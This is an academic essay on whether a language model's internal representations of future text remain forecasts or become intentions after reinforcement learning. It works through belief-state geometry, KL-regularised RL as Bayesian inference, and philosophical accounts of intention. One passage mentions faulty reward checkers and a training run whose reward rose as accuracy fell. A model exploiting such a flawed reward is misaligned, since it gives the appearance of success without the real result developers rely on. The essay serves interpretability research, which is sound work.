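# Predictions or intentions? Representations of the future in language models after reinforcement learning

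## Belief states and the argument that reinforcement learning removes their object

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. A program generates text by repeatedly sampling a token, appending it to the text and running the model again. The network computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce each set of probabilities. Researchers can often use these intermediate numbers to recover information about text that the model has not yet written. An internal state that carries such information is a future-encoding representation.

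The information could be a forecast, like a listener's guess about how someone else's sentence will end, or an intention, like a speaker's plan for how their own sentence will end. Which description fits may depend on training, because developers first train language models to predict text that others wrote, and then train them using scores for text the models write themselves.

### From predicting text to earning reward

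Training begins with prediction. Developers collect an enormous body of text, run the model over it, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, they minimise

−E[ Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ],

where the average runs over passages from the corpus. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this cross-entropy loss as the usual practice. The product is a base model. Given a question, a base model may supply an answer, but it may just as well supply four more questions, since exam papers are in the corpus too.

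Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. These numbers are the model's internal states, or activations. Researchers usually examine them with a probe, a small predictor that they train to recover a specific quantity from them.

Several more stages turn a base model into an assistant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes the standard order. First comes supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the prediction loss but applies it to pairs of prompts and desirable answers, so that the model is still imitating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as people would. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model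 scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E over prompts x of { E over y sampled from π [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) }.

Here y is an answer, r is its score, π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the model, with weight β, for moving its probabilities away from those of the frozen copy. A language model in this role is called a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions.

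Reasoning RL replaces the scoring network with a check, so the reward depends on whether the model's final answer to a mathematics problem is right or its program passes its tests. Lambert's course slides list checkable rewards beside human preferences in one pipeline, which developers now run for many rounds. The KL penalty has become optional, and *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current recipes set β to zero. A post-trained model is therefore a base model after some mixture of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning, in proportions that vary considerably between models.

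### What a belief state is

Suppose a hidden source is equally likely to be type A or type B. It writes two symbols. The first is x with probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, and otherwise it is y. The second symbol, which ends the text, is "win" with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B.

A reader who knows all this, but not the type, sees x. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | x) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

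The reader's belief state is now (2/3, 1/3): two thirds on A, one third on B. The forecast of "win" follows from it:

P(win | x) = 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.70.

If the source had produced y, belief in A would have dropped to 1/4 and the forecast to 0.45. Before any symbol appeared, the forecast was 0.60, which is the average of 0.70 and 0.45 weighted by how often x and y occur.

The source here is the process, with hidden states and probabilities, that produces the sequence. A belief state is the probability distribution over those hidden states, given the sequence so far. It describes what the source is like, while the forecast is one of many things a reader can calculate from it.

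In most processes of interest the hidden state also changes as the source writes. The standard model for this is the hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random among a set of hidden states and emits a token at each move. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. If the current belief is the row vector η, then the belief after seeing x is

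η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is just the probability of seeing x. In the example the type never changes and the matrix for x has only 0.8 and 0.4 on its diagonal. The numerator is then (0.4, 0.2), the denominator is 0.6, and the result is again (2/3, 1/3).

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state without reference to hidden states, as any summary b of the history that predicts the rest of the sequence as well as the history itself does: E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | history] for every bounded function f. The two definitions agree on hidden Markov models, where the distribution over hidden states is such a summary. For reinforcement learning, it matters that the first definition requires a source with hidden states, while the second requires only a probability distribution over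 sequences.

### Belief states inside a transformer

The claim that trained networks contain belief states goes back to *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, a small hidden Markov model with three hidden states and a three-letter alphabet. The transformer was given only the letters, but the researchers knew the process and could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each hidden state, and the correct belief states for Mess3 form a fractal inside that triangle.

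The experimenters tested whether the same shape existed in the network. For each input, they paired the transformer's last-layer activations (64 numbers) with the correct belief state (three probabilities). They then used linear regression to find the flat projection of the activations that best matched the beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The shape emerged gradually over training. When the experimenters shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of a flexible projection.

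Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. Its belief state and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only its forecast of the next token would show the same fractal. The two can differ in a simpler process, which repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. For a reader who joins at an unknown point, "01" and "10" lead to the same next-token forecast but different belief states. After "01", the random bit must come next, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certainly 0. After "10", the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4.

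Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process with many such cases. The process generates two random bits and then a third bit that records whether the first two differ. An ideal reader passes through 36 distinct belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. The researchers compared the distances between the network's representations of these states with the distances between the true beliefs and found a close fit (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Distances between next-token forecasts fitted the representations much less well (R² of 0.31). The belief states appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer.

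Training a network to predict the next token should produce states that also hold information about later tokens, because two histories can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the tenth. A network that immediately discarded the difference between them would predict the tenth token less well, and its loss there would be higher. The theorem behind this reasoning strictly applies only to recurrent networks, which have to carry everything forward in one state. Transformers can look back at the earlier text, so for them the conclusion is a hypothesis that the experiments support.

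Those experiments were small, with at most five hidden states, and they did not test whether the network used the representation it held. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models and did no further training. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The team then intervened on the part of the activations the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as accurate as in the untouched model but became much worse when the team inserted an unrelated belief, which indicates that the models used these states to predict.

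Evidence from ordinary prose is more limited, mostly because nobody knows the hidden states of the process that produces it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for triangle-like structures and their higher-dimensional relatives in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The search found 13 priority candidates, but only a few passed a test of whether they carry predictive information beyond that of any single feature, and the paper presents the finding as preliminary. The claim that a base model has beliefs about the people who wrote its training text is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, from processes that experimenters built.

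### The argument

If a base model's states are beliefs about the source that generates its training data, one argument holds that reinforcement learning leaves those beliefs with nothing to be about, because the model is no longer trained to predict a source.

1. A belief state is about a generating process. It assigns probabilities to that process's hidden states.
2. Training on prediction supplies such a process, namely whatever produced the corpus, and the loss is lower for a model whose states track it.
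3. Reinforcement learning rewards samples that the model itself wrote. The reward does not depend on whether the model's probabilities fit a corpus.
4. So after reinforcement learning the model's states do not describe any generating process.
5. So what those states encode about the future is the model's intention.

Others have made parts of this argument separately. In a comment on Adam Shai's 2024 forum post about the Mess3 result, one reader observed that a model reading a prompt is matching its state to the state of the text's source, and then asked, of a model that has begun to write, "what is it synchronizing to?" This is close to step 4, but the worry applies to any model that generates text, including base models. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) make a point similar to step 3 in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They describe base models as models of the world and RLHF models as agents, ask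 what the RLHF models are doing if they are not predicting, and answer that they follow "implicit blueprints" for long answers. Li, Zheng and colleagues directly study what happens to belief states when a model is "post-trained to act rather than to predict". Neither paper takes step 5.

Step 2 is more plausible than it may seem, even though no three-state machine produced the corpus. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can represent any set of token sequences if it can have infinitely many states. The process that generates the sequences can also include agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent, and linear probes recovered these beliefs almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the belief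 about one agent with a belief from a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied.

Writers have plans, and a good predictor of their text will represent those plans. A base model halfway through a detective story may well assign probabilities to which character the author has chosen as the murderer. This state encodes information about the future, including an intention, but the intention is the author's and the model is forecasting it. So detailed information about a coming plot twist, or about a rhyme several words ahead, cannot by itself show whether a model's state is a prediction or an intention. If reinforcement learning makes a difference, it must change the status of the information or what the model does with it.

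Step 3 describes the reward term correctly, and the behaviour of trained models fits it. Li, Shi and colleagues compared versions of the Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after RLHF on nine bodies of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even on chat and instruction data, which is the sort of text they are meant to produce. They remained worse after the researchers trained both versions further on the text in question. But post-training involves more than the reward term. Supervised fine-tuning is prediction on a smaller corpus, and the KL penalty, where developers use it, ties the policy to a model that learned by prediction.

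The move from 3 to 4 is harder to defend, because step 3 concerns what the training signal depends on and step 4 concerns what the states inside the network describe. Training can leave a representation intact even when the training signal doesn't depend on it. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested this with small networks whose correct belief states they could calculate. The hidden state of their process had two parts, and the reward in post-training depended on only one of them. In every transformer run without weight decay (a pressure that shrinks a network's weights), information about the other part stayed more than 90% as recoverable as before, so long as it made a difference to the next token. Its effect on the network's choices often changed, however. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that ignored the unrewarded part, the information was 98% as recoverable as in the base model, but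 the network's choices were only 15% as sensitive to it. With a KL penalty of ordinary strength, the choices still depended on it.

Whether a state that survives in this way still describes the same process depends on what makes an internal state about something. One view is that a state is about whatever it reliably varies with. A post-trained network that still distinguishes type A from type B on seeing x would then still have a belief about the type. Another view is that a state is about whatever training currently requires it to track, so it could stop being about the type once the prediction loss is removed, even if its values stay the same. The argument depends on something like the second view, and the experiments do not establish which view is correct.

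Step 4 is also too broad. A post-trained model spends much of its time processing text it did not write, such as questions, documents, web pages and program output. This text has a source outside the model, and inferring what that source is like helps the model earn reward. Shai and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out from the context which user it is dealing with. Step 4 is plausible only for states about the model's own future words, and even there it depends on the first definition of a belief state. The second definition requires only a distribution over sequences, which a post-trained model certainly produces. The reward-weighted distribution, which is the optimum under a KL penalty, is another candidate.

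Even if step 4 is true, step 5 does not follow without the further premise that a state which encodes the future but does not describe a generating process can only be an intention. Such a state could also be a leftover forecast that the network still computes but no longer uses. It could be a forecast of the model's own output, accurate because the model has become more predictable. Or it could be an estimate of success. In the example, a reader who has seen x gives "win" a probability of 0.70. If every text that ends in "win" receives one unit of reward, 0.70 is also the expected reward. That number would be useful for a network trained by reinforcement learning to represent, but representing it does not require an intention, since a person can make the same estimate about a bet without intending anything.

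The state could also influence what the model writes without being an intention, because a base model's forecasts do this too. When a base model writes, the probability it assigns to "win" determines how often it writes "win". Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what else an intention requires.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. A person who has decided to take the early train usually also believes that they will take it. Similarly, a post-trained model could have both intentions and states that accurately describe a generating process. Neither establishing nor refuting step 4 would therefore settle whether the conclusion is true.

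## Whether a generating process remains after reinforcement learning

Step 4 of the argument is that a model's states describe no generating process once reward has replaced prediction. One reply is that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty still defines such a process. The training objective has exactly one best solution, a probability distribution over texts determined by the base model and the reward. A process that generates texts with those probabilities therefore exists, at least mathematically, and it has belief states. But nothing outside the model follows this process, and many current training methods drop the penalty that defines it.

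### The distribution that a KL penalty selects

Fix a prompt, and let π₀ be the model before reinforcement learning, the frozen copy to which the KL penalty refers. For a policy π, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where both sums run over all complete texts y. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

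The terms in square brackets are positive but don't sum to one. If Z is their sum, then dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the unique maximum is at π = π\*, the reward-weighted distribution π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

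Step 3 correctly states that the reward itself does not depend on how well the model's probabilities fit a corpus. But the last form of the objective shows that the reward and the penalty together measure how well those probabilities fit a particular distribution, although no corpus has that distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this distribution as a posterior. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and Bayes' rule combines them to give π\*. Their appendix gives an example. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π\* is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Other rewards work the same way, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π\* unchanged,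 and a reward that is never positive is the logarithm of some probability.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty makes a model's output degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They therefore attribute the success of RLHF to distribution matching. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) generalises the point by showing that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

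If the Bayesian reading is right, a model after RLHF still resembles a predictor, but of a distribution it was never given samples from. This doesn't show that the model lacks intentions, because the equivalence between inference and decision works in both directions. The reading comes from control as inference, a framework that represents a decision as an inference about what an agent does, given that it succeeds. A chess player's choice of move can be represented in the same way, even though the player has intentions.

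Prediction and penalised reinforcement learning also measure the fit differently. Training on a corpus minimises KL(source ‖ model), an average over the source's texts, so the divergence rises sharply if the model gives a low probability to anything that the source writes. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ π\*), an average over the model's own texts, so a model can leave out whole groups of texts that are likely under π\* with only a small increase in the divergence. The difference disappears only if the model matches the target exactly.

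An early experiment shows that the source of the training text can make little difference to the result. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) trained small recurrent networks to match a distribution defined by scores on strings of 30 binary digits. Some networks were trained by ordinary prediction on samples from that distribution. Others were trained by a variant of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, on strings generated by an earlier version of the same network and weighted by score. Averaged over several settings, the two methods' losses on held-out strings differed by less than 2%. The experiment compared only outputs, so the internal states might have differed. But if two networks generate nearly the same strings with nearly the same frequencies, it would be odd to hold that one network's states describe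 a process and the other's do not. Anyone who holds this must believe that what a state is about depends on the history of training as well as on what the state now does.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, start from the same optimum but borrow their vocabulary from physics. The reward is negative energy, and low-energy texts are more probable. They then consider a model that repeatedly revises its answer, moving from answer f to answer g with probability T(g|f), and make two assumptions. The reward for a revision is the improvement in some underlying quality score, and the base model moves between any two answers in proportion to how common each answer is in the data. It follows that

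log( T(g|f) / T(f|g) ) = V(f) − V(g)

for some potential V that is generally lower for better answers. (This V is unrelated to the one in the next derivation.) A chain of revisions with this property settles into a fixed distribution concentrated on low-potential answers. After a bad answer, it tends to move back towards good ones. So a tendency to recover from mistakes can come from fixed transition probabilities alone. The second assumption is doubtful, however. It is plausible if revisions between two answers are about equally common in both directions, but people turn errors into corrections much more often than they do the reverse.

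### How a final reward affects earlier tokens

The formula for π\* concerns complete texts, whereas a language model chooses one token at a time. To convert one into the other, let s be the text so far, and let π₀(s) be the total probability that the base model gives to texts that begin with s. The corresponding total under π\* is

π\*(s) = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z = π₀(s) · E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z,

where the sum runs over texts beginning with s and the expectation is over the base model's continuations of s. Now define

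V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s],

so that the expectation equals exp(V(s)/β). The probability of the next token a is the total for the extended text divided by the total for s. Z cancels, leaving

π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp( (V(s,a) − V(s)) / β ),

where V(s,a) is the value of V once a has joined the text.

V(s) is an average of the rewards the base model would earn by continuing from s, with extra weight on the best outcomes. It is close to the ordinary mean when β is large and to the highest reward the base model could reach when β is small. A token becomes more probable if it raises V and less probable if it lowers V, so a reward given only at the end of a text changes the probabilities of tokens from the start.

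Several recent papers use this result to design training methods. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a token-by-token training objective from it. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that the terms (V(s,a) − V(s))/β sum over a whole text to log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)). It also warns that a final verdict does not by itself determine how to divide the credit among tokens. In the derivation above, the base model determines the division, because V averages over the base model's continuations. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) starts from the penalty and similarly finds that the appropriate weight on a token depends on everything still to come.

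If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V depends on only one feature of the text so far, the probability p(s) that the base model would succeed from there:

V(s) = β log( 1 + p(s) · (exp(1/β) − 1) ).

The optimal policy therefore chooses each token as if it had the base model's forecast of success for every possible next token. V(s) also equals the optimal policy's expected reward from s, minus its expected KL penalty from s onward. This is a good reason to look for estimates of success inside post-trained models, although a network could learn the adjusted token probabilities without computing V as a separate quantity.

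### The example with a reward

In the earlier example, a source is equally likely to be type A or type B, and writes x or y followed by an ending. The two endings are "win", which earns a reward of 1, and "lose", which earns 0. With β set to 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each winning text by e, about 2.72, before rescaling.

| Text | Base probability | Weight | Reward-weighted probability |
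|---|---|---|---|
| x, win | 0.42 | 2.72 | 0.56 |
| x, lose | 0.18 | 1 | 0.09 |
| y, win | 0.18 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| y, lose | 0.22 | 1 | 0.11 |

The probability of "win" rises from 0.60 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.70 to 0.86 after x. The probability of x also rises, from 0.60 to 0.65, although the reward doesn't depend on the first symbol. V is 0.71 before any symbol and 0.79 after x, so the probability of x is multiplied by exp(0.08), or about 1.08.

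The optimum still loses a fifth of the time because winning more often would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The base model has an average reward of 0.60 and no penalty. The reward-weighted policy has an average reward of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.09, for a net 0.71. A policy that always won, while keeping the base model's proportions of x and y among winning texts, would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.51, for a net 0.49, which is lower than the base model's 0.60.

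The belief state changes too. To find it after x, give each type its prior probability, multiply by its probability of producing x, and multiply again by its average weight over the two endings:

A: 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9e + 0.1) = 1.02

B: 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.3e + 0.7) = 0.30

Belief in A after x is therefore 1.02/1.32, or 0.77, where it was 0.67 before.

These numbers are the correct beliefs about a second source of the same kind as the first. It is type A with probability 0.63, and it writes x with probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, as before, and then "win" with probability 0.96 under A and 0.54 under B. Another way to get the same distribution of texts is to run the original source, keep every winning text and discard 63% of the losing ones at random. In this example, the reweighted process needs no new hidden states, but it would need more if the reward depended on something the hidden states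 don't record, such as the validity of a long proof.

So a belief state does exist after reinforcement learning, but it can no longer be right or wrong about the type. In the first source, something chose A or B before the first symbol appeared. When a trained policy writes x, nothing has chosen a type. The probabilities of the texts don't determine one either, because, as Ehrlich and colleagues stress, many different hidden mechanisms can produce the same texts equally often. To say that belief in A is 0.77, one has to carry the labels A and B over from the original source. One can check that "win" follows x with probability 0.86 without those labels, by sampling from the policy.

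In this example, an experiment could check whether the network represents 0.67 after x, as it would if it had kept its old belief states, or 0.77, as it would if its states tracked the reweighted process. In a process with enough different histories, the two sets of beliefs form different shapes, and a probe could distinguish them.

### Training without a penalty or without reaching the optimum

All of this assumes a KL penalty. Without one, the objective is just the expected reward, and the best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. If one text scores highest, the optimal policy writes it every time. That policy is still a generating process, but a trivial one, because its belief state has no uncertainty left to represent.

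If many texts tie for the highest score, the reward does not determine how often the policy should write each of them. In the example, a policy that always writes "x, win" earns the same as one that always writes "y, win". With a penalty, texts with equal rewards receive equal weights, so they keep the relative frequencies they had under the base model. This is why the winning texts in the table have a ratio of 7 to 3 both before and after. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) proves a general version for groups of outputs that amount to the same action. Such ties arise in mathematics problems, which may have a huge number of correct written solutions, all with a reward of 1. Without a penalty, the distribution over solutions that a model ends up with depends on where training started, which solutions it happened to sample and how the algorithm updates the model, so the base model and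 the reward alone don't determine it.

Some newer recipes for reasoning RL leave out the KL penalty towards a reference model. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the version behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 included the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) omits it because holding the model near its starting point limits the search for new ways of reasoning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

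Some developers keep a penalty, but it doesn't always lead to π\*. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when rewards were rare, so the researchers added one with a weight of 0.04. But their networks were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from a recent snapshot of the policy. Such a penalty limits the size of each step but doesn't tie the model to a base model. If every step reached its own optimum, n steps would produce π₀(y) exp(n·r(y)/β), and the reward's influence would grow without limit.

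Very small penalties have almost no effect on the optimum either. The same paper uses a weight of 0.001 when training a language model on grade-school mathematics. With that weight and a fixed reference model, the optimum would multiply the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by e to the power 1,000, which is practically the base model's distribution given that the answer is correct. No real training run gets that far, so what the model learns depends on when training stops.

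A model whose training stops early can still be in the reward-weighted family. Tan and Hong assume an idealised form of training, natural gradient flow, in which the policy passes through distributions of the form π₀(y) exp(λ·r(y)), with λ growing over time. Each of these is a reward-weighted distribution with β equal to 1/λ. In the example, a run that stopped when the probability of "win" reached 0.70 would have exactly the distribution that β = 2.3 gives at the optimum. The policy follows the same path even with no penalty in the objective, because π₀ is the initial model and the stopping time determines β. A model trained with β set to zero might therefore be close to a reward-weighted distribution.

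Some indirect evidence suggests that real training stays near this path. During RLHF, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Korbak and colleagues say their view does not yet explain this regularity, but it follows from the formula for small changes, where the gain in reward is about √(2 · variance of the reward · KL). In the example, this gives a gain of 0.21, and the true gain is 0.20. The square-root pattern is weak evidence, since other paths could also produce it. Real training also departs from the ideal because it updates shared weights, limits the size of each update and gets no direct signal from answers that the model never samples.

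Errors in the reward are a different problem, because they leave a generating process in place but change which one it is. If a faulty checker also gave a reward of 1 to the text "y, lose", the optimal probability of x would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, whereas a correct checker would raise it to 0.65. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, and that in two well-known projects the people comparing answers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Checkable rewards can also be faulty. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In Bayesian terms, the posterior favors texts that score well, which may not be good texts.

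### Text that the model reads but does not write

Many post-trained models now act as agents, which write commands or search queries and read the results. These results come from outside the model, but in most current training developers exclude them from the loss, so they do not preserve the training signal that step 2 relied on.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, explains why the loss excludes the rows that a database returns. Including them would reward the model for memorising their contents, and tokens that the model did not generate would distort the updates. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that without this masking, unexpected tool output makes training unstable. The returned text stays in the context and can affect the model's next step, but training no longer directly rewards the model for predicting it.

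Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured one drawback of this convention. They fine-tuned language models on 50,000 transcripts of work in a computer terminal, about 45% of which was terminal output. When the loss covered only the commands and reasoning, the models became worse than the base model at predicting what the terminal would return. This happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, so reward did not cause the decline.

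Training on the terminal output as well prevented the decline. After later reinforcement learning, the smaller model succeeded on 7.2% of first attempts at a set of terminal tasks, compared with 5.6% for the standard method. The larger model did slightly worse on first attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks given sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%). The researchers also tested ECHO, which adds a small prediction loss on tool output during reinforcement learning itself. So developers choose whether to include a prediction signal, and some have begun to add one.

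Tool output also changes the next-token formula, whose derivation assumed that each token the model adds determines the next state of the text. That assumption fails when a tool replies unpredictably. Training can change what the model writes but not how the tool behaves, so the correct formula replaces V(s,a) with the ordinary average of V over the tool's possible replies.

Suppose a model runs a test that passes half the time whatever the model does, and a pass earns a reward of 1. Reweighting complete transcripts, as one would for text the model wrote alone, would put the probability of a pass at 0.73 when β is 1. But the test still passes half the time, so a policy that relied on 0.73 would overestimate its chances. After x, by contrast, 0.86 is the right forecast for "win" because the trained policy writes "win" that often. Reward should therefore change a model's forecasts of its own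 words, but not its forecasts of how a given tool will respond. The simple Bayesian reading doesn't make this distinction, since it reweights everything in the transcript.

### A policy and its environment as one process

A broader reply to step 4 does not depend on a penalty or an optimum. When a trained model exchanges text with users and tools, the result is a transcript, and each possible transcript has some probability. The model and its environment together are therefore a generating process, however the model was trained.

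In support of this, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process over two streams of symbols can arise from two agents in a feedback loop, each of which reads the other's symbols, updates a memory and responds. In the proof, the probability of a transcript is a product of factors, one for each symbol given everything before it. The factors for one stream's symbols define the first agent, and the rest define the second. If the two memories start independent, an observer's belief about the pair always splits into one belief about each agent.

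In their experiments, small transformers kept separate beliefs about two simulated agents, which shows that networks can learn this structure. The fit was very close (an R² of at least 0.992 for both agents), although replacing a belief steered the predictions less well for some other processes. But the researchers trained these networks only to observe, by predicting the next token in sequences that two other agents had generated. A model after reinforcement learning takes part in the interaction itself, so these results don't show whether it has similar beliefs about its environment or itself.

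The reply also risks being trivial. The theorem covers a thermostat and a room, a lookup table and the person who consults it, and two people in conversation who both have definite intentions about what they will say. A description that fits all of these cannot help decide whether a model's states are predictions or intentions. Step 4 is also a claim about what the states inside a model describe, whereas the theorem establishes only that there is a process to describe.

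Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that some division into agents is always possible, but argue that its usefulness is a quantitative question, which they propose to answer by counting dimensions. In one experiment, between three and five agents passed messages around a ring, and the networks' internal states needed almost exactly as many dimensions as separate beliefs about each agent would require. A single combined belief would have needed between 2.5 and 11 times as many. In another experiment, the researchers hid one of two agents' symbols from the network. The correct belief then no longer split into separate parts and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the networks' states also took up more dimensions. These results could have come out otherwise. Testing the claim that a post-trained model's states describe a process in a similar way requires specifying the process, calculating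 its belief states and checking whether they match the model's states better than the alternatives do.

Specifying the process means deciding which part of the interaction the states describe. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts what the environment will return for any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts what the agent will do for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the transcripts that the two actually produce together.

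A full model of the environment and a joint model of the agent and environment can differ greatly in size. In one of their examples, the environment contains a hidden bit that the agent observes through noise. One action replaces the bit with the result of a new coin flip, and the other leaves it alone. An agent that left the bit alone indefinitely could keep gathering evidence about its value, so a full environment model needs infinitely many states. But the agent in the example never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, so the joint model needs only five states.

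Learning from its own transcripts puts little pressure on a model to represent more than the joint process. The model could predict those transcripts very well without representing what would happen if it acted differently. To find out whether it represents the environment itself, an experimenter would have to make it take actions it would not normally take and test whether its states still predict the environment's response.

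Feedback can also make a state look like foresight when it is not. Ehrlich and colleagues describe an agent that sends random bits to a partner that copies them back. The agent's outputs predict its future inputs perfectly, but only because they become those inputs. Similarly, each token a language model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. A probe that recovers later text from an earlier state may therefore be detecting information about the environment, or only the beginnings of something the model was about to write anyway.

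Information of the second kind is only partly comparable to belief states. A model's forecasts of its own words can still be right or wrong. If a trained policy writes "win" after x 86% of the time but still carries the old figure of 0.70, that forecast is mistaken. So, contrary to step 4, these states do have a process to describe. But that process is the model's own writing, which the states may help to determine, whereas a reader's beliefs about the original source had no influence on what that source would write.

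## What would make a representation of the future an intention

A state can help bring about what it represents without being an intention. Someone who lies in bed convinced that they won't sleep may stay awake because of that conviction. Their belief is about their own future, is accurate, and helps cause what it predicts, but they don't intend to stay awake. So even if a post-trained model's states represent only its own upcoming text and influence that text, step 5 still needs an account of what else an intention involves.

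### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually start with direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while an intention should make the world match it. The same column of monthly figures, for example, can be a record of a household's spending or a budget for it. The only difference is what needs correcting when the figures and the spending don't match, which is the figures if they are a record and the spending if they are a budget.

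In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams makes the same contrast. The belief that there is beer in the fridge has a descriptive function, while the intention to put some there has a directive function.

It is hard to tell whether a language model's state has a descriptive or a directive function. The trained policy writes "win" after x 86% of the time but still carries an internal figure of 0.70, and these numbers don't determine where the error is. The figure is wrong if its function is descriptive, but if its function is directive, the figure is fine and the policy writes "win" too often.

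Direction of fit also doesn't distinguish intentions from desires, so an intention must play some role that a desire doesn't. Someone can want to eat a cake and want to lose weight, and both desires motivate them to change the world.

### Commitment and the five properties

The most influential account of that further role comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises it, an intention makes the agent look for a way to achieve the intended outcome, keeps it from adopting conflicting intentions, and leads it to track whether its attempts are succeeding. The agent must believe that the outcome is possible, but need not intend every side effect it expects. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque compressed the idea into the phrase "choice with commitment".

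Someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch has stopped weighing lunch against a day trip. They look up the route, turn down other invitations for the same hour, and don't reconsider without a reason. Someone who merely predicts that they will end up at lunch need not do any of this.

Williams draws five properties of intentions from this literature and checks language models against them. The first is directive function. The second is distance in time, since people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years. The third is abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves almost all the details open. The fourth is commitment, which means both settling on one of several incompatible options and sticking with it. The fifth is planning, in which an intention prompts further intentions about means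 and rules out conflicting ones.

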